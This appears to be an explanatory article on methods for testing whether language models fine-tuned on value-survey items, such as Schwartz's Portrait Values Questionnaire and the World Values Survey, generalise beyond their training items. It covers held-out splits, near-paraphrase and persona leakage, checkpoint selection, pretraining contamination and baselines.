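# Testing whether language models fine-tuned on value-survey items generalise to unseen value questions

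## Value surveys, fine-tuning and three explanations for a changed answer

A value survey is a questionnaire that measures how much importance people attach to broad goals such as safety, independence or respect for tradition. Social scientists use them to compare individuals and countries. More recently, AI researchers have put the same questions to language models. Some researchers also fine-tune a model on survey answers, continuing its training on a small, specific set of examples, and then ask it survey questions that were not among those examples. If the model answers the new questions as intended, the training has had some effect beyond its own material, but it is harder to tell how large that effect is. The model may have stored a list of answers, learned a trick that works only on questionnaires, or come to weigh the value being tested differently wherever that value matters.

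### Items, scales and constructs

Survey researchers call a complete questionnaire, with its response scale and scoring rules, an instrument, and each statement or question in it an item. The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) is an instrument whose items are short descriptions of people. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, the psychologist Schwartz (2023) proposed a 21-item version for the European Social Survey. One item reads "It is important to him to live in secure surroundings ..." Respondents rate how much this person is like them on a six-point scale from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". Schwartz infers their values from these answers rather than asking them to rate security as an abstract idea.

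The World Values Survey, a global academic programme that interviews people in their homes, uses plainer questions. In one, respondents rate how important friends are in their life from 1 (very important) to 4 (not at all important). Many other scales run the opposite way. This matters because a model can learn a digit without learning what it stands for.

A construct is the attribute that several items measure together. In the PVQ, the construct Security has two items, the one above and another about a country safe from threats and a protected social order. A respondent's Security score is the average of the two. A single item is a poor substitute for a construct because people can give the same answer for different reasons. Schwartz checked this with a question about national priorities that offered "fighting rising prices" as a choice. Across eleven samples from seven countries, that choice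 was associated with a preference for order and stability in about a third of the samples and with a preference for power and achievement in another third, so the motive behind it apparently varied.

Scores also need a correction for the way people use scales, since some respondents rate nearly everything as important. One remedy is to subtract a respondent's average over all items from the average for each value:

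centred score for a value = mean of that value's items − mean of all items

Someone who averages 5 on Security and 4.2 overall gets a centred Security score of +0.8. The scores are centred because the survey measures how important values are relative to one another. If all of a model's ratings fell by one point, its centred scores would stay the same.

### Schwartz's ten values

In Schwartz's theory, ten basic values form a circle. Self-direction (independent thought and action) is followed by Universalism (concern for all people and for nature) and Benevolence (care for the people one is close to). Conformity (restraint of impulses that would upset others) and Tradition (respect for inherited customs) share the next segment. The remaining values are, in order, Security (safety and stability of self, relationships and society), Power (status and control), Achievement (success by social standards),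 Hedonism (pleasure) and Stimulation (novelty and excitement), which is next to Self-direction.

Neighbouring values in the circle have similar motives. Values on opposite sides tend to conflict, because acting on one gets in the way of the other. For example, a person who looks for novelty will find it hard to keep everything settled. Schwartz reports this basic structure in samples from 67 nations. In a study of Israeli students who completed both the PVQ and an older instrument with a different format, Security scores on the two correlated at 0.67. PVQ Security correlated at 0.22 with Conformity on the older instrument, at −0.32 with Self-direction and at −0.30 with Stimulation. The last three correlations are modest, but they have the signs the circle predicts.

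The circle also explains why a value's rating needs to be read alongside the ratings of other values. Most decisions involve several values, and in a later summary of the theory Schwartz (2022) holds that trade-offs among the relevant, competing values guide attitudes and behaviour. Someone who rates Security highly may still take a risky job if Achievement matters more to them.

### How a model learns from survey answers

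A training example for survey fine-tuning consists of a prompt and a target. The prompt contains an item inside a template, the surrounding text that gives the scale and the instructions for answering. In one template from *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (Nie, Mai and colleagues, 2025), the model must rate how much a statement motivates its actions by replying with a single integer from 1 (hardly ever) to 6 (consistently). The target is that integer.

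A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Suppose that after a statement about safety it gives the digit 5 a probability of 0.70 and the digit 1 a probability of 0.02. If the target is 1, the usual training loss for this example is

loss = −ln p(1 | prompt) = −ln 0.02 ≈ 3.9

In supervised fine-tuning, the trainers supply the right answer for each prompt. Training then makes that answer more likely by slightly adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the loss. Once the model gives the digit 1 a probability of 0.95, the loss is about 0.05 and there is little left to correct.

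Researchers often leave the original weights alone and train a small set of added ones. The common method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A model stores most of its weights in large matrices. LoRA freezes such a matrix W and adds a correction built from two thin matrices, B and A:

W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

Here the rank, r, is the number of columns in B and rows in A, and α scales the correction. If W has d rows and k columns, training adjusts r(d + k) numbers instead of the d × k adjusted in full training. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows and a rank of 8, that means adjusting 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.4% as many. Nie and colleagues used a rank of 256, which would adjust one eighth as many numbers as full training for a matrix of that size.

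A low-rank correction is small, but it has enough room to store the training answers by rote, so its size does not show that the model learned something general. Nie and colleagues wrote 594 value statements. Storing one of six ratings for each takes about 1,500 bits, and the correction has many thousands of adjustable numbers in every matrix it changes.

The target digit also comes without a reason. Any internal change that makes 1 likely after statements about safety lowers the loss, whether it affects how the model responds to those sentences, how it responds to the questionnaire format, or how important safety is in its decisions generally. The training data alone cannot show which of these changes fine-tuning has produced.

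### Giving a model a profile and predicting people

Researchers fine-tune on surveys for two purposes, with different standards of success.

One purpose of fine-tuning is to give the model a chosen value profile. The trainers pick a target value, such as Security, and choose its ratings, while the other values keep the ratings the model gave before training. The profile isn't based on any human respondent's answers. If the trainers chose low ratings for Security, the training succeeds when the model rates Security low and rates the other values as it did before. It succeeds in a stronger sense if the model's advice and choices also follow the profile.

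The other purpose is to predict how people answer. The prompt then describes a respondent, and the target is the answer that respondent gave. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) trains a model this way on World Values Survey questions and respondents from 12 countries. The model returns an integer on the question's scale and is tested on questions it did not train on. Success means matching human answers, whatever they are. On the question about friends, 48% of the 2,596 respondents in the United States file of the World Values Survey (2024) called friends very important and 41% rather important. In the China file of the World Values Survey (2023), the figures were 35.5% and 56% of 3,036 respondents. (These percentages come from unweighted interview counts, so they are not estimates for the two populations.) A good predictor has to reproduce both the difference between the countries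 and the disagreement within each.

A model can meet one of these standards and fail the other. A model that rates Security at 1 for every respondent follows a low-Security profile perfectly but predicts people very badly. A model can also predict survey answers very well without changing how it weighs safety when it gives advice. A skill confined to surveys may be enough for a research group that only wants to estimate survey answers, but a developer who wants a model to act on a profile could mistake that skill for success. Why a model answers correctly therefore matters most when it is meant to act on a profile, as in the following example.

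### One model, three explanations

A hypothetical model rates most statements about safety at 5 out of 6. Its trainers write fifty Security statements about homes, health and money, and set the target rating for each at 1. They add statements about eight other values, using the model's own earlier ratings as targets, but include none about Stimulation. After training, they test the model on a held-out item, meaning one whose answer they didn't use to train the model or choose its final version. The item is "I want reliable locks on my front door", and the model rates it 1, as intended.

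Item memorisation would explain this if the training data contained something like "Good locks on my front door matter to me." The model would have stored its answer to that sentence and given the same digit for the new one because the two are similar. A statement about border defence, which resembles none of the fifty training items, would still get a 5. The next section discusses the design question of how different an item must be from the training items to test more than memory.

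The model may instead have learned a survey-bound rule, by which it recognises that a survey item is about Security and gives the rating that goes with Security. A language model can probably sort sentences by topic before any fine-tuning, so it only has to learn to link one topic to one digit. That small change is enough to get the full reduction in loss. Under this explanation, the model also gives a 1 to the item about border defence and to every other item in the questionnaire that it recognises as Security. But if a user asks whether to keep her savings in the bank or put them into a friend's restaurant, the model gives the same advice as before training.

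If fine-tuning has changed a broader disposition, the model would give safety less weight in its advice as well, and in other wordings, formats and decisions where nobody mentions a survey. In one case from Nie and colleagues, a person who has only recently got out of debt refuses a close friend a large loan, and the friend is hurt. A judge who cares a great deal about Security will tend to find the refusal reasonable. Giving Security less weight should make the model more likely to blame the person who refused, but it need not reverse the verdict, because loyalty and generosity also bear on the case.

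*Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason not to assume the broader explanation by default. It compared models' answers to World Values Survey questions with their ratings of actions in everyday scenes. For instance, it paired the question about the importance of family with a scene in which a spouse suggests taking elderly parents into the home. The models' survey answers correlated only weakly with the actions they favoured, so training that changes one may well leave the other unchanged. Nie and colleagues found such a split for Conformity, where ratings fell on held-out items but moral judgments did not move in the expected direction. For several other values the judgments did, so the split is not a general rule.

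The three explanations can also all be true of the same model. It might memorise some sentences, sort the rest by topic and give slightly different advice than it did before fine-tuning.

Five tests help to distinguish the three explanations. One needs a reverse-keyed item, which is worded against the value it measures, so that a consistent respondent gives it the opposite rating. For Security, this could be "I see no point in avoiding danger." None of the 21 items Schwartz proposed is reverse-keyed, so testers who start from the PVQ have to write their own. The table assumes that before training the model rated Security items at 5, the reverse-keyed item at 2 and Stimulation items at 4.

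| Test | Item memorisation | Survey-bound rule | Broader disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained item in a new template | 1, if the stored sentence still triggers the answer | 1, if the prompt still looks like a survey | Low rating |
| New item of the same construct (border defence) | 5, as before training | 1 | Low rating |
| Reverse-keyed item ("no point in avoiding danger") | 2, as before training | 1, if the rule goes by topic alone | 5 or 6 |
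| Untrained construct (Stimulation) | 4, as before training | 4, as before training | 4, or somewhat higher |
| Practical dilemma (the refused loan) | No change | No change | More probability on blaming the refusal |

The new template is the least useful for telling the explanations apart, but it shows whether the result depends on one exact prompt. Some variation in answers is normal. When Shen and colleagues changed the prompt style and the order and labels of the options, models' answers shifted even though the questions' meaning stayed the same.

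A low rating on the new item, the test most people mean by generalisation, is evidence against memorisation. It does not separate a rule from a disposition, since both predict a low rating. The reverse-keyed item is more informative, provided the testers know the model's rating from before fine-tuning. Without that rating, they would struggle to tell a 1 produced by the topic rule from a 2 produced by a model that has only memorised its answers. A high rating is good evidence against a rule based on topic alone. It is weaker evidence for a disposition, because a rule that also takes into account whether a statement favours or rejects safety would produce the same 5 or 6 without any effect outside the survey.

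The prediction for Stimulation is the least certain in the table. People who care less about Security tend to care more about Stimulation, but this correlation across people does not establish that lowering one value in a single person raises the other. It is even weaker evidence that a language model's ratings follow the same circular structure. Finding no change in Stimulation would therefore prove very little, though a large rise would be interesting.

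So the dilemma is the only row where a rule limited to surveys and a broader disposition must lead to different answers. It is also the noisiest row, because many considerations besides Security affect the verdict.

### What "disposition" means here

A model's disposition describes what the model would do under certain conditions. Solubility is a similar property, since sugar is soluble even if it is never put in water. Saying that the example model has a lower disposition towards Security means that, over many situations in which safety competes with something else, its outputs favour safety less often or less strongly than they did before training. Anyone can check this by comparing outputs, and the comparison does not depend on whether the model feels anything about safety.

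Schwartz describes people's values as beliefs closely linked to emotion, so that someone who prizes independence becomes upset when it is threatened. But he uses behaviour to judge whether people's self-reports might be mere "lip-service", citing studies of voting, consumer purchases and the choice of a university subject. In his own Israeli data, students who leaned towards nationalist parties averaged 4.63 on Security, compared with 3.72 for those who leaned towards liberal parties.

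The human data also show how uneven such a pattern can be. In a sample of 3,210 South Africans, Security correlated at −0.31 with a scale of change-seeking and at −0.06 with alcohol use. Both correlations are in the direction the theory predicts, but the second is so small that a study of a few dozen drinkers would almost certainly have failed to detect it. Likewise, a model that gives the same verdict on the loan before and after training may have changed in ways that a single dilemma is not sensitive enough to detect.

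## Choosing held-out items and checking that they are unseen

A correct answer to a held-out item is stronger evidence the less that item resembles the training data. Making held-out items less similar has a drawback, because the model can't learn from items that testers hold back. *Survey-to-Behavior* (Nie, Mai and colleagues, 2025), the first version of *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, builds its 594 statements around 54 narrow goals. Psychologists call such narrow parts of a construct facets. Seven of these facets belong to Security: a sense of belonging, good health, freedom from debt, neatness, a comfortable life, a safe country and a stable society. At an average of 11 statements per facet, Security has about 77.

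### How far a test item is from training

The table lists five kinds of test set, from nearest to furthest, with their costs for a test of lowered Security.

| Test set | What a correct answer can rule out | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Trained item in a new template | None of the three explanations, only dependence on one exact prompt | No statements, a few templates |
| New item of the same facet | Item memorisation, if training contains no close paraphrase | 14 of 77 Security statements, at two per facet |
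| New facet | Item memorisation, including paraphrases | About 11 Security statements per facet |
| New construct | Item memorisation, and a rule limited to trained constructs | Every statement of that construct, about 33 for Stimulation |
| New instrument | Item memorisation, and a rule tied to one questionnaire's wording or scale | No training items, but the testers need comparable scoring |

None of these can completely rule out that the model has learned a rule that applies only to surveys, since every test set in the table is still a survey. But if Security ratings fall on new items about health and stay high on another questionnaire, the training has probably not produced a broad disposition.

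Suppose the training data contains "I pay off my credit card in full every month" and the test contains a new item from the same facet, "I would rather drive an old car than borrow for a new one." Both are about debt, but someone who had memorised a rating for the first would have little reason to apply it to the second. The test would be much weaker if the new item were "I always clear my credit card balance."

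Holding out a whole facet removes most of that worry. A model trained on the six Security facets other than debt has not memorised any sentence that resembles a statement about borrowing. If it still gives the trained rating, it is apparently treating debt as a Security matter, through either a rule or a disposition. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may never have grouped that facet with Security. Many readers would place neatness under Conformity, for example. Before training, testers can ask the original model which construct each statement belongs to and exclude the facets it places elsewhere.

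When held-out items measure a new construct, the training gives the model no rating to carry over, so testers look for a side effect, such as higher Stimulation ratings after training has lowered Security ratings. Nie and colleagues' design works against such effects because its training data includes examples of every non-target value with their original ratings. To look for a rise in Stimulation, testers have to leave that value out of the training data. A rise would then be hard to explain by a rule that only links Security to low digits, provided that ordinary retraining doesn't cause the same rise.

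When models are trained to predict human answers, a new construct is a topic that none of the training questions cover, and right answers exist for it. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) tested models on new topics in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*. They trained the models to predict how groups of Americans answer, using 3,229 questions from the American Trends Panel, a series of polls by the Pew Research Center. Each round of the panel has its own topics. They left out the 14 rounds, including one about firearms, that were used for OpinionQA, an existing test set of about 500 questions. They also tested on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. Leaving out whole rounds keeps questions that pollsters wrote together on the same side of the split. It doesn't guarantee that every test question is new, because two American pollsters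 can ask about the same issue in nearly the same words, so testers still need to compare the wording.

A new instrument can also reverse the scale. On the scale Nie and colleagues used, 1 means that a statement hardly ever motivates the model. If testers number the PVQ's options in their usual order, 1 means "very much like me". A model that has learned only to answer 1 on Security items would then rate itself as very much like someone who avoids danger, which is the opposite of what its trainers wanted.

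### Splitting by row, statement or facet

Many test sets that look new are in fact the nearest kind in the table. This happens when testers split the data after they have combined items with templates. Nie and colleagues report about 16,000 training samples from their 594 statements, which fits 27 templates:

594 × 27 = 16,038 rows

Suppose a tester shuffles these rows and holds out a random tenth, or about 1,604. On average, the number of a statement's rows that stay in the training data is

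27 × 0.9 = 24.3

The chance that all 27 rows of a statement land in the test set is 0.1²⁷, which is effectively zero. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁷, or about 94%. The test set would therefore contain some 560 of the 594 statements, and the model would have trained on each of these about 24 times in other templates. A model that had only memorised the 594 ratings could score almost perfectly. The test measures only whether the model can handle a change of template, even though the tester could truthfully report that none of the test prompts appeared in training.

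The remedy is to assign each statement to one side before adding the templates. For a more demanding test, the tester assigns whole facets.

| Split | Training rows | Test rows | Overlap with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tenth of rows | 14,434 | 1,604 | About 24 other rows of each test statement |
| 59 whole statements | 14,445 | 1,593 | Other statements of the same facets |
| 6 whole facets (66 statements) | 14,256 | 1,782 | Other facets of the same constructs, where these exist |

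The row counts are nearly the same in all three cases, so if a paper reports only "10% held out", readers cannot tell which test it ran. There is also less evidence than the row counts suggest. The 1,593 rows in the statement split contain only 59 statements, each rated 27 times in slightly different prompts, and ratings of the same statement will usually be similar.

A random draw of statements can also miss a value. Hedonism has a single facet, the wish for pleasure, and about 11 statements. If each statement has a one-in-ten chance of selection, there is a 31% chance (0.9¹¹) that the test set contains no Hedonism statements. Drawing a fixed number of statements from each facet avoids this. Holding out whole facets doesn't work for Hedonism, because holding out its only facet would leave no Hedonism statements in the training set.

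Nie and colleagues seem to have split their data by statement. The revised version of their paper has 2,916 held-out rows, which is exactly 108 statements in 27 templates each. Hedonism accounts for 54 of those rows, or two statements, and two statements from each of 54 facets would also make 108. If they drew the statements this way, their survey results are evidence against sentence memorisation, but the training data includes other statements about the same narrow goal as each held-out statement. The results don't show whether lower ratings for health and neatness would carry over to debt.

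A tester could train seven Security models, each with a different facet left out, so that the conclusion doesn't depend on which facet was chosen. Nie and colleagues report about three hours of training per value on a single GPU, so this would take about 21 hours for one model family.

*The Limits of Simulated Societies* also holds out whole questions, training on 15 of its 21 World Values Survey questions and testing on the other six. It describes this as a test on unseen value domains, which is too strong, because all three question clusters in the test also have questions in training. The fourth cluster, economic questions, has no test items. One test question asks how important family is, while the training set asks the same about friends and religion. Another asks whether homosexuality is justifiable, and a training question asks the same about divorce. The test question about confidence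 in the government is less similar to anything in training, because the only training question in its cluster asks respondents to place themselves on a left–right scale.

### Near-paraphrases in the training data

Even when no statement appears in both the training and held-out sets, a held-out item is not truly unseen if a training item says the same thing in different words. This is a real risk when a language model writes the items. Nie and colleagues prompted a model to write ten first-person statements for one facet, each describing a specific action or habit in at most 30 words. They asked for variety across areas such as family, work and school, and writing all ten together gives the model a chance to avoid repeating itself. But the statements share a facet, a length limit and an example sentence, so some may still be similar. Nie and colleagues describe no check for near-duplicates.

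Embeddings offer a quick first check. An embedding model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, or vector, so that sentences with similar meanings usually get vectors pointing in similar directions. For two vectors a and b, the standard measure is

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

which is 1 when they point in exactly the same direction and around 0 when they are unrelated. For every held-out item, the tester finds the most similar training item and sorts the pairs from most to least similar.

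It is hard to choose a similarity threshold for deciding whether an item is unseen. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, compared questionnaire items with short definitions of the constructs they measure. The average similarity was 0.41 for a 40-item version of the PVQ and 0.19 for a questionnaire on manipulative and callous traits. A threshold that works for one instrument could therefore be far too strict or too loose for another. A better reference point is the similarity between training items that people have already judged to be clearly different.

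People should then read the closest pairs, because "I keep my savings in a safe account" and "I never keep my savings in a safe account" can have very similar embeddings, although a consistent respondent would answer them differently. Two readers who haven't seen the model's results can each judge whether a person who remembered the answer to the training item could reuse it for the held-out item. If they think so, the tester should put both items on the same side of the split.

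The same applies to rewritten versions. In their revised paper, Nie and colleagues had a model turn each statement into one with an opposing perspective, and they rewrote some statements in more active or passive language. If a rewrite is in the test set while its source is in the training data, the test item isn't independent, whatever its similarity score. (Opposed statements are useful for other reasons, which have to do with separating a value from its wording.)

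### Test answers hidden in the respondent description

When a model predicts human answers, the description of the respondent can reveal part of an answer. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, each prompt contains a persona of 59 to 70 words based on a real respondent's data. The persona gives the respondent's age, sex and country, and places them on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. The World Values Survey computes the index behind each scale from twelve survey questions. The study reduces each index to three levels and puts the level into words, such as "strongly traditional and authority-respecting".

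Two of the six test questions are part of the self-expression index: Q29, which asks whether men make better political leaders than women, and Q182, which asks whether homosexuality is justifiable. For these two questions, the model therefore has to predict a person's answer from a description that depends partly on that answer. The effect may be small, since each question is only one of twelve and reducing the index to three levels discards most of the detail. But for someone near the boundary between two levels, the answer to Q182 could determine which level they are assigned.

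Ziaei found the overlap and checked its effect in two ways. The first used only the human data. For each question, she compared guessing the most common answer in the respondent's country with guessing the most common answer among people in that country who had the same self-expression level. Knowing the level improved the guess by 7.0 percentage points on Q29, 1.7 points on Q182, and 0.1 points on Q189, a question about wife-beating that isn't part of the index. The correlations between level and answer were 0.33, 0.42 and 0.09 respectively.

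These figures show that the persona carries information about Q29 and Q182, but not how much of that information is leakage. People who accept divorce are more likely to accept homosexuality, so an index built from the other eleven questions would help to predict the answer even without any leakage. Q189 is a weak control because most respondents choose "never justifiable", so no description can improve the prediction much. A better control would be a question that the index doesn't use but that measures a closely related attitude.

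In the second check, Ziaei recalculated the results without the two affected questions and concluded that the models' ordering on accuracy and diversity was unchanged. That is true of the main comparison. On the remaining four questions, the fine-tuned models are still more accurate than the models they started from, and their answers still vary less. But the full ranking does change. The study measures diversity by spread retention, the standard deviation of a model's answers divided by that of the human answers. On all six questions GPT-4o scores 0.58 and the fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter model 0.50, while on the four clean questions they score 0.41 and 0.43. (Accuracy rises for every model in the comparison, probably because people agree more on the questions that remain, so the rise reveals nothing about the leak.)

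Excluding test questions also doesn't remove the effects of overlap in training. Two training questions, about the importance of religion and whether divorce is justifiable, are used to compute the same two indices. The persona's value phrases may have predicted the answers to these questions unusually well, and the model may have learned to rely on the phrases for every question. Ziaei did not rebuild the personas without the overlapping questions, so her check does not rule this out.

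The proper remedy is for the tester to trace every phrase in the description back to the survey questions behind it and recalculate each index without any question that appears in the test. If the recalculated level still predicts the answer, the prediction is a legitimate inference from the person's other views. Sometimes it is simpler to drop the question from the test. Ziaei, for example, used a question about trust in other people to write the personas and left it out of the evaluation.

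A similar leak can occur when researchers train a model to follow a value profile. If the test prompt describes the model as caring little about safety, the model can give a low Security rating just by following the prompt.

### Choosing a model on the test items

Training produces a series of checkpoints, or saved versions of the model. If testers choose the checkpoint that scores best on the held-out items, those items no longer provide an independent test, even though the model never trained on them.

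Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and their scores differ only by chance. Each score is an average over 14 Security statements whose rating drops have a standard deviation of one point. The standard error is 1/√14, or 0.27 points, and the best of ten independent scores will on average be about 1.54 standard errors too high:

1.54 × 0.27 ≈ 0.41 points

A bias of that size matters on a six-point scale. The real bias would usually be smaller, because checkpoints from the same training run share much of their error, but it grows as researchers try more learning rates and templates.

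The remedy is to make these choices using a third set of items, often called a development set, which should be as far from the training data as the test set is. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* instead set aside 5% of the training sample to decide when to stop training one of its models. Those examples come from the same 15 questions as the rest of the sample, so they show how well the model predicts other answers to familiar questions. They would give little warning if it were getting worse at unfamiliar ones. The test questions were not used in this decision, so it did not contaminate the test.

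Ziaei later tried mixing in answers from a second model that had no survey training. She used a fifth of the test examples to choose the second model's share of the mix and reported the result on the other four fifths. Both parts contain the same six questions, so the result is for new examples of questions she had already used to choose the share. The bias is probably small because she chose only one number, but she suggests that an independently collected development set would be better.

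Nie and colleagues have a milder version of the problem. Their revised paper compares fine-tuning with activation steering, which changes a model's output by adding a vector to its internal state at a chosen layer. They chose that layer using results on the survey test split, so steering's survey scores are probably somewhat too high. This choice doesn't make fine-tuning look better than it is.

### What a model knows before fine-tuning

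A split controls only the data researchers add during fine-tuning, and the model's earlier training data may already include a published questionnaire. Han and colleagues, in a study released in October 2025 and since revised, tested 21 models on the PVQ-40, a 44-item personality inventory, and questionnaires on moral views and on manipulative and callous traits. They distinguished three kinds of contamination: knowledge of the items, knowledge of how the items are scored, and the ability to produce a requested score. They call the first kind "item memorisation", by which they mean that the model learned the wording before any fine-tuning, with no trained rating attached.

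Han and colleagues used two tasks to measure how well the model knew the items. In the first, the model received a questionnaire's name and an item's number and had to write out the item. They removed refusals and calculated the embedding similarity between the model's text and the real item. In the second, they hid the word that a psychologist had chosen as the item's most informative and counted how often the model supplied it.

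For knowledge of scoring, the model had to match each item to one of the questionnaire's constructs. Precision is the share of items the model labelled Security that really measure Security, and recall is the share of Security items it found. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Han and colleagues averaged this over constructs, so perfect sorting scores 1. They also asked the model how many points each response option earns, including on reverse-scored items. Finally, they gave the model an item and a target score and asked it to choose the option that produces that score.

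| Task | Average for all four questionnaires | PVQ-40 | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write out the item (similarity) | 0.31 | 0.37 | Definition of the construct: 0.32 overall, 0.41 for the PVQ-40 |
| Supply the hidden word (share correct) | 0.39 | 0.57 | Low-scoring models on the PVQ-40: 0.41 |
| Match item to construct (F1) | 0.94 | 0.91 | Guessing among ten values: 0.10 |
| Give the points for each option (mean error) | 0.44 | 0.28 | Guessing on a six-point scale: 1.94 |
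| Produce a requested score (mean error) | 0.45 | 0.35 | Guessing on a six-point scale: 2.17 |

The evidence that models can recite items is weak on average. Their attempts were about as close to the real wording as a plain definition of the construct would have been, and slightly less close for the PVQ-40. Some models clearly reproduced the items better. GPT-5 reached a similarity of 0.56 and supplied 79% of the hidden words, while Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.10 and 35%. The hidden-word results are hard to interpret because a reader can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence. Han and colleagues had no model they knew to be uncontaminated, so they used the 10th percentile of their 21 models for comparison, and they advise treating that comparison with caution.

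Matching items to constructs was nearly perfect, with an F1 score of 0.94. This does not require having seen the questionnaire, because the prompt listed the possible constructs and any English reader can tell that a sentence about avoiding danger belongs under Security. The score is therefore weak evidence of contamination in the strict sense, but it matters a great deal for survey fine-tuning.

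Memorising every PVQ item word for word wouldn't help a model guess that its trainers chose a rating of 1 for Security, because the trainers made that choice themselves and it appears in no published text. Being able to sort items by construct does help, because that is most of what a survey-bound rule requires, and these results show that models can do it before any fine-tuning. Qwen3-14B, the smallest model in the study among those whose names give their size, already scored 0.94. The models Nie and colleagues trained are smaller still, at seven to eight billion parameters, but they can probably sort such sentences to some extent.

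The requested-score task supports the same conclusion. Without fine-tuning, models came within half a point of the requested score on average, and GPT-5 came within 0.1. The prompt named the construct and told the model to allow for reversed scoring, which made the task easier than an ordinary survey. Still, if a model can produce a low Security score on request, fine-tuning may have done little more than make it answer that way without being asked.

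Newly written items help when the test uses a published instrument and recognising it could affect the model's answers. A model that identifies a PVQ item might give the kind of profile that research papers describe, or use a scoring key it has read. New wording makes both less likely. The model can still recognise the construct, as it should, because a Security item that no reader could connect with security would be a bad item. Testers can measure this recognition by asking the original model to match the new items to a list of constructs. If it does so almost perfectly, a correct rating after training is evidence against recall but doesn't rule out the survey-bound rule. Such checks are cheap, since Han and colleagues spent only about 50 US dollars on all their experiments.

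Researchers have tested the PVQ on people in many countries, but nobody knows whether new items measure the same construct until people have answered them. Using both allows a comparison. If Security ratings fall on PVQ items but not on new ones, recognition of the questionnaire is a plausible explanation.

Prior exposure is a more direct problem when the task is to predict human answers, because the correct answers may be public. The World Values Survey publishes its results by country, so a model's training data could include the share of Americans who call friends very important. Rewording the question doesn't help much, since the model may still reproduce the published percentages, and the survey has no human answers to the new wording. A cleaner test uses questions whose results came out after the model's training cutoff.

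### Making and documenting a split

1. Write down which explanation the test should rule out and choose the distance accordingly. A claim about the whole of Security needs at least one held-out facet.
2. Give every item an identifier, a facet and a construct. Group near-paraphrases and rewritten versions with their source.
3. Divide these groups into training, development and test sets, drawing from each construct, and only then add the templates. Keep a few templates for testing too.
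4. For each test item, find the most similar training and development items, and have two people read the closest pairs.
5. Trace everything else in the prompt, including respondent descriptions, back to its source. Rebuild any part that uses a test answer.
6. Before training, ask the original model to reconstruct the test items and sort them by construct, and keep its results.
7. Save the test set in a dated file and use it only after choosing the final model. If anyone looks at the results and then changes the training, draw a new test set.
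8. Publish the item lists, the random seed and the number of distinct items per construct on each side, along with the number of rows. Include the closest training item for each test item, so that readers can judge the distance for themselves.

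## Baselines and control models

If a model's ratings of held-out Security items average 1.4 after fine-tuning, testers can't yet conclude that the training generalised. The original model may have already rated those items low, or any training on survey prompts might have lowered the ratings. Testers can check these possibilities with a baseline or a control model. A baseline is either the model before fine-tuning or a simple predictor that sets a score to beat. A control model is trained in the same way as the tested model, but with one part of the training changed.

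### The original model and the baseline-tuned model

Running the original model on the held-out items shows how it rates them before fine-tuning. If it already rates them at 2, training towards a 1 can lower the ratings by at most one point, so a small drop doesn't mean the training failed. Similarly, ratings near the top of the scale have little room to rise. Nie and colleagues worked mainly with lowered values because their original models already rated most values highly.

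Subtracting a model's original ratings from its ratings after fine-tuning leaves the side effects of training in the result. Nie and colleagues therefore trained a baseline-tuned model with the same prompts and procedure but kept all the ratings at their original values. Any difference between this model and the one trained to lower Security should come from the changed Security ratings.

A drop in ratings can differ considerably depending on whether it is measured from the original model or the baseline-tuned model. In this design, the "original" rating of a statement is a majority vote over all the templates. Suppose the original model rates a statement 5 in 15 templates and 3 in the other 12, for an average of 4.11. The majority rating is 5, so the baseline-tuned model learns to answer 5 in all 27 templates. Its average rises by 0.89 points, although the tuning was not meant to change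 it. If the Security model answers 1 throughout, its drop is 3.11 points from the original model and 4 points from the baseline-tuned one. The effect is probably weaker on held-out statements, but a paper should still specify which starting point it used. Nie and colleagues specify that they compare moral judgments with the baseline-tuned model, but their definition of the survey rating drop does not specify a starting point.

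The baseline-tuned model is an imperfect control because it is trained on answers the original model was already likely to give. In the earlier example, a digit with a probability of 0.70 gives a loss of 0.36, against 3.9 for the new target of 1, so training on unchanged ratings will usually alter the weights less. If the Security model answers the refused-loan question differently from the baseline-tuned model, the cause could be the lower Security ratings or a larger change to the weights.

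A model trained to lower a different value helps separate the effect of lowering Security from the general effects of fine-tuning, because it is disturbed in a similar way. Achievement would be a reasonable choice, since it is neither next to Security nor opposite it in Schwartz's circle. If the Achievement model's verdict on the loan shifts just as far, the shift has little to do with Security. A project that trains one model per value, as Nie and colleagues did, can make this comparison without further training.

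### Easy questions and similar wording

When the task is to predict people's answers, some questions are easy because most people agree. The modal-answer baseline always gives the most common human answer. On the question about the importance of friends, the most common answer among American and Chinese respondents combined is "rather important", which is right for 49% of them. Using each country's own most common answer raises this to 52%, so a model that gets 51% right on this question does worse than a prediction based on country alone.

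*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) builds this baseline by finding the most common answer among half of the respondents and scoring it on the other half, so that no respondent is used for both steps. A stronger version for the World Values Survey uses the most common answer among people with the same country, education and age group. If fewer than 20 people match, it uses the most common answer in the whole country.

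The modal-answer baseline has an advantage over the model because it uses human answers to the test question itself. Nobody could build it for a question that no survey has asked. A model that scores below it may still have learned something useful, so testers also need a baseline that uses only the training questions.

A nearest-neighbour baseline finds the trained item most similar to the test item and returns that item's answer, so its score measures how well surface similarity alone predicts answers. The method predates survey fine-tuning. *VQA* (2015), on answering questions about images, used both a nearest-neighbour baseline and one that always gave the most popular answer. *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (2020) tried nearest-neighbour models because many test questions in its datasets overlapped with training questions.

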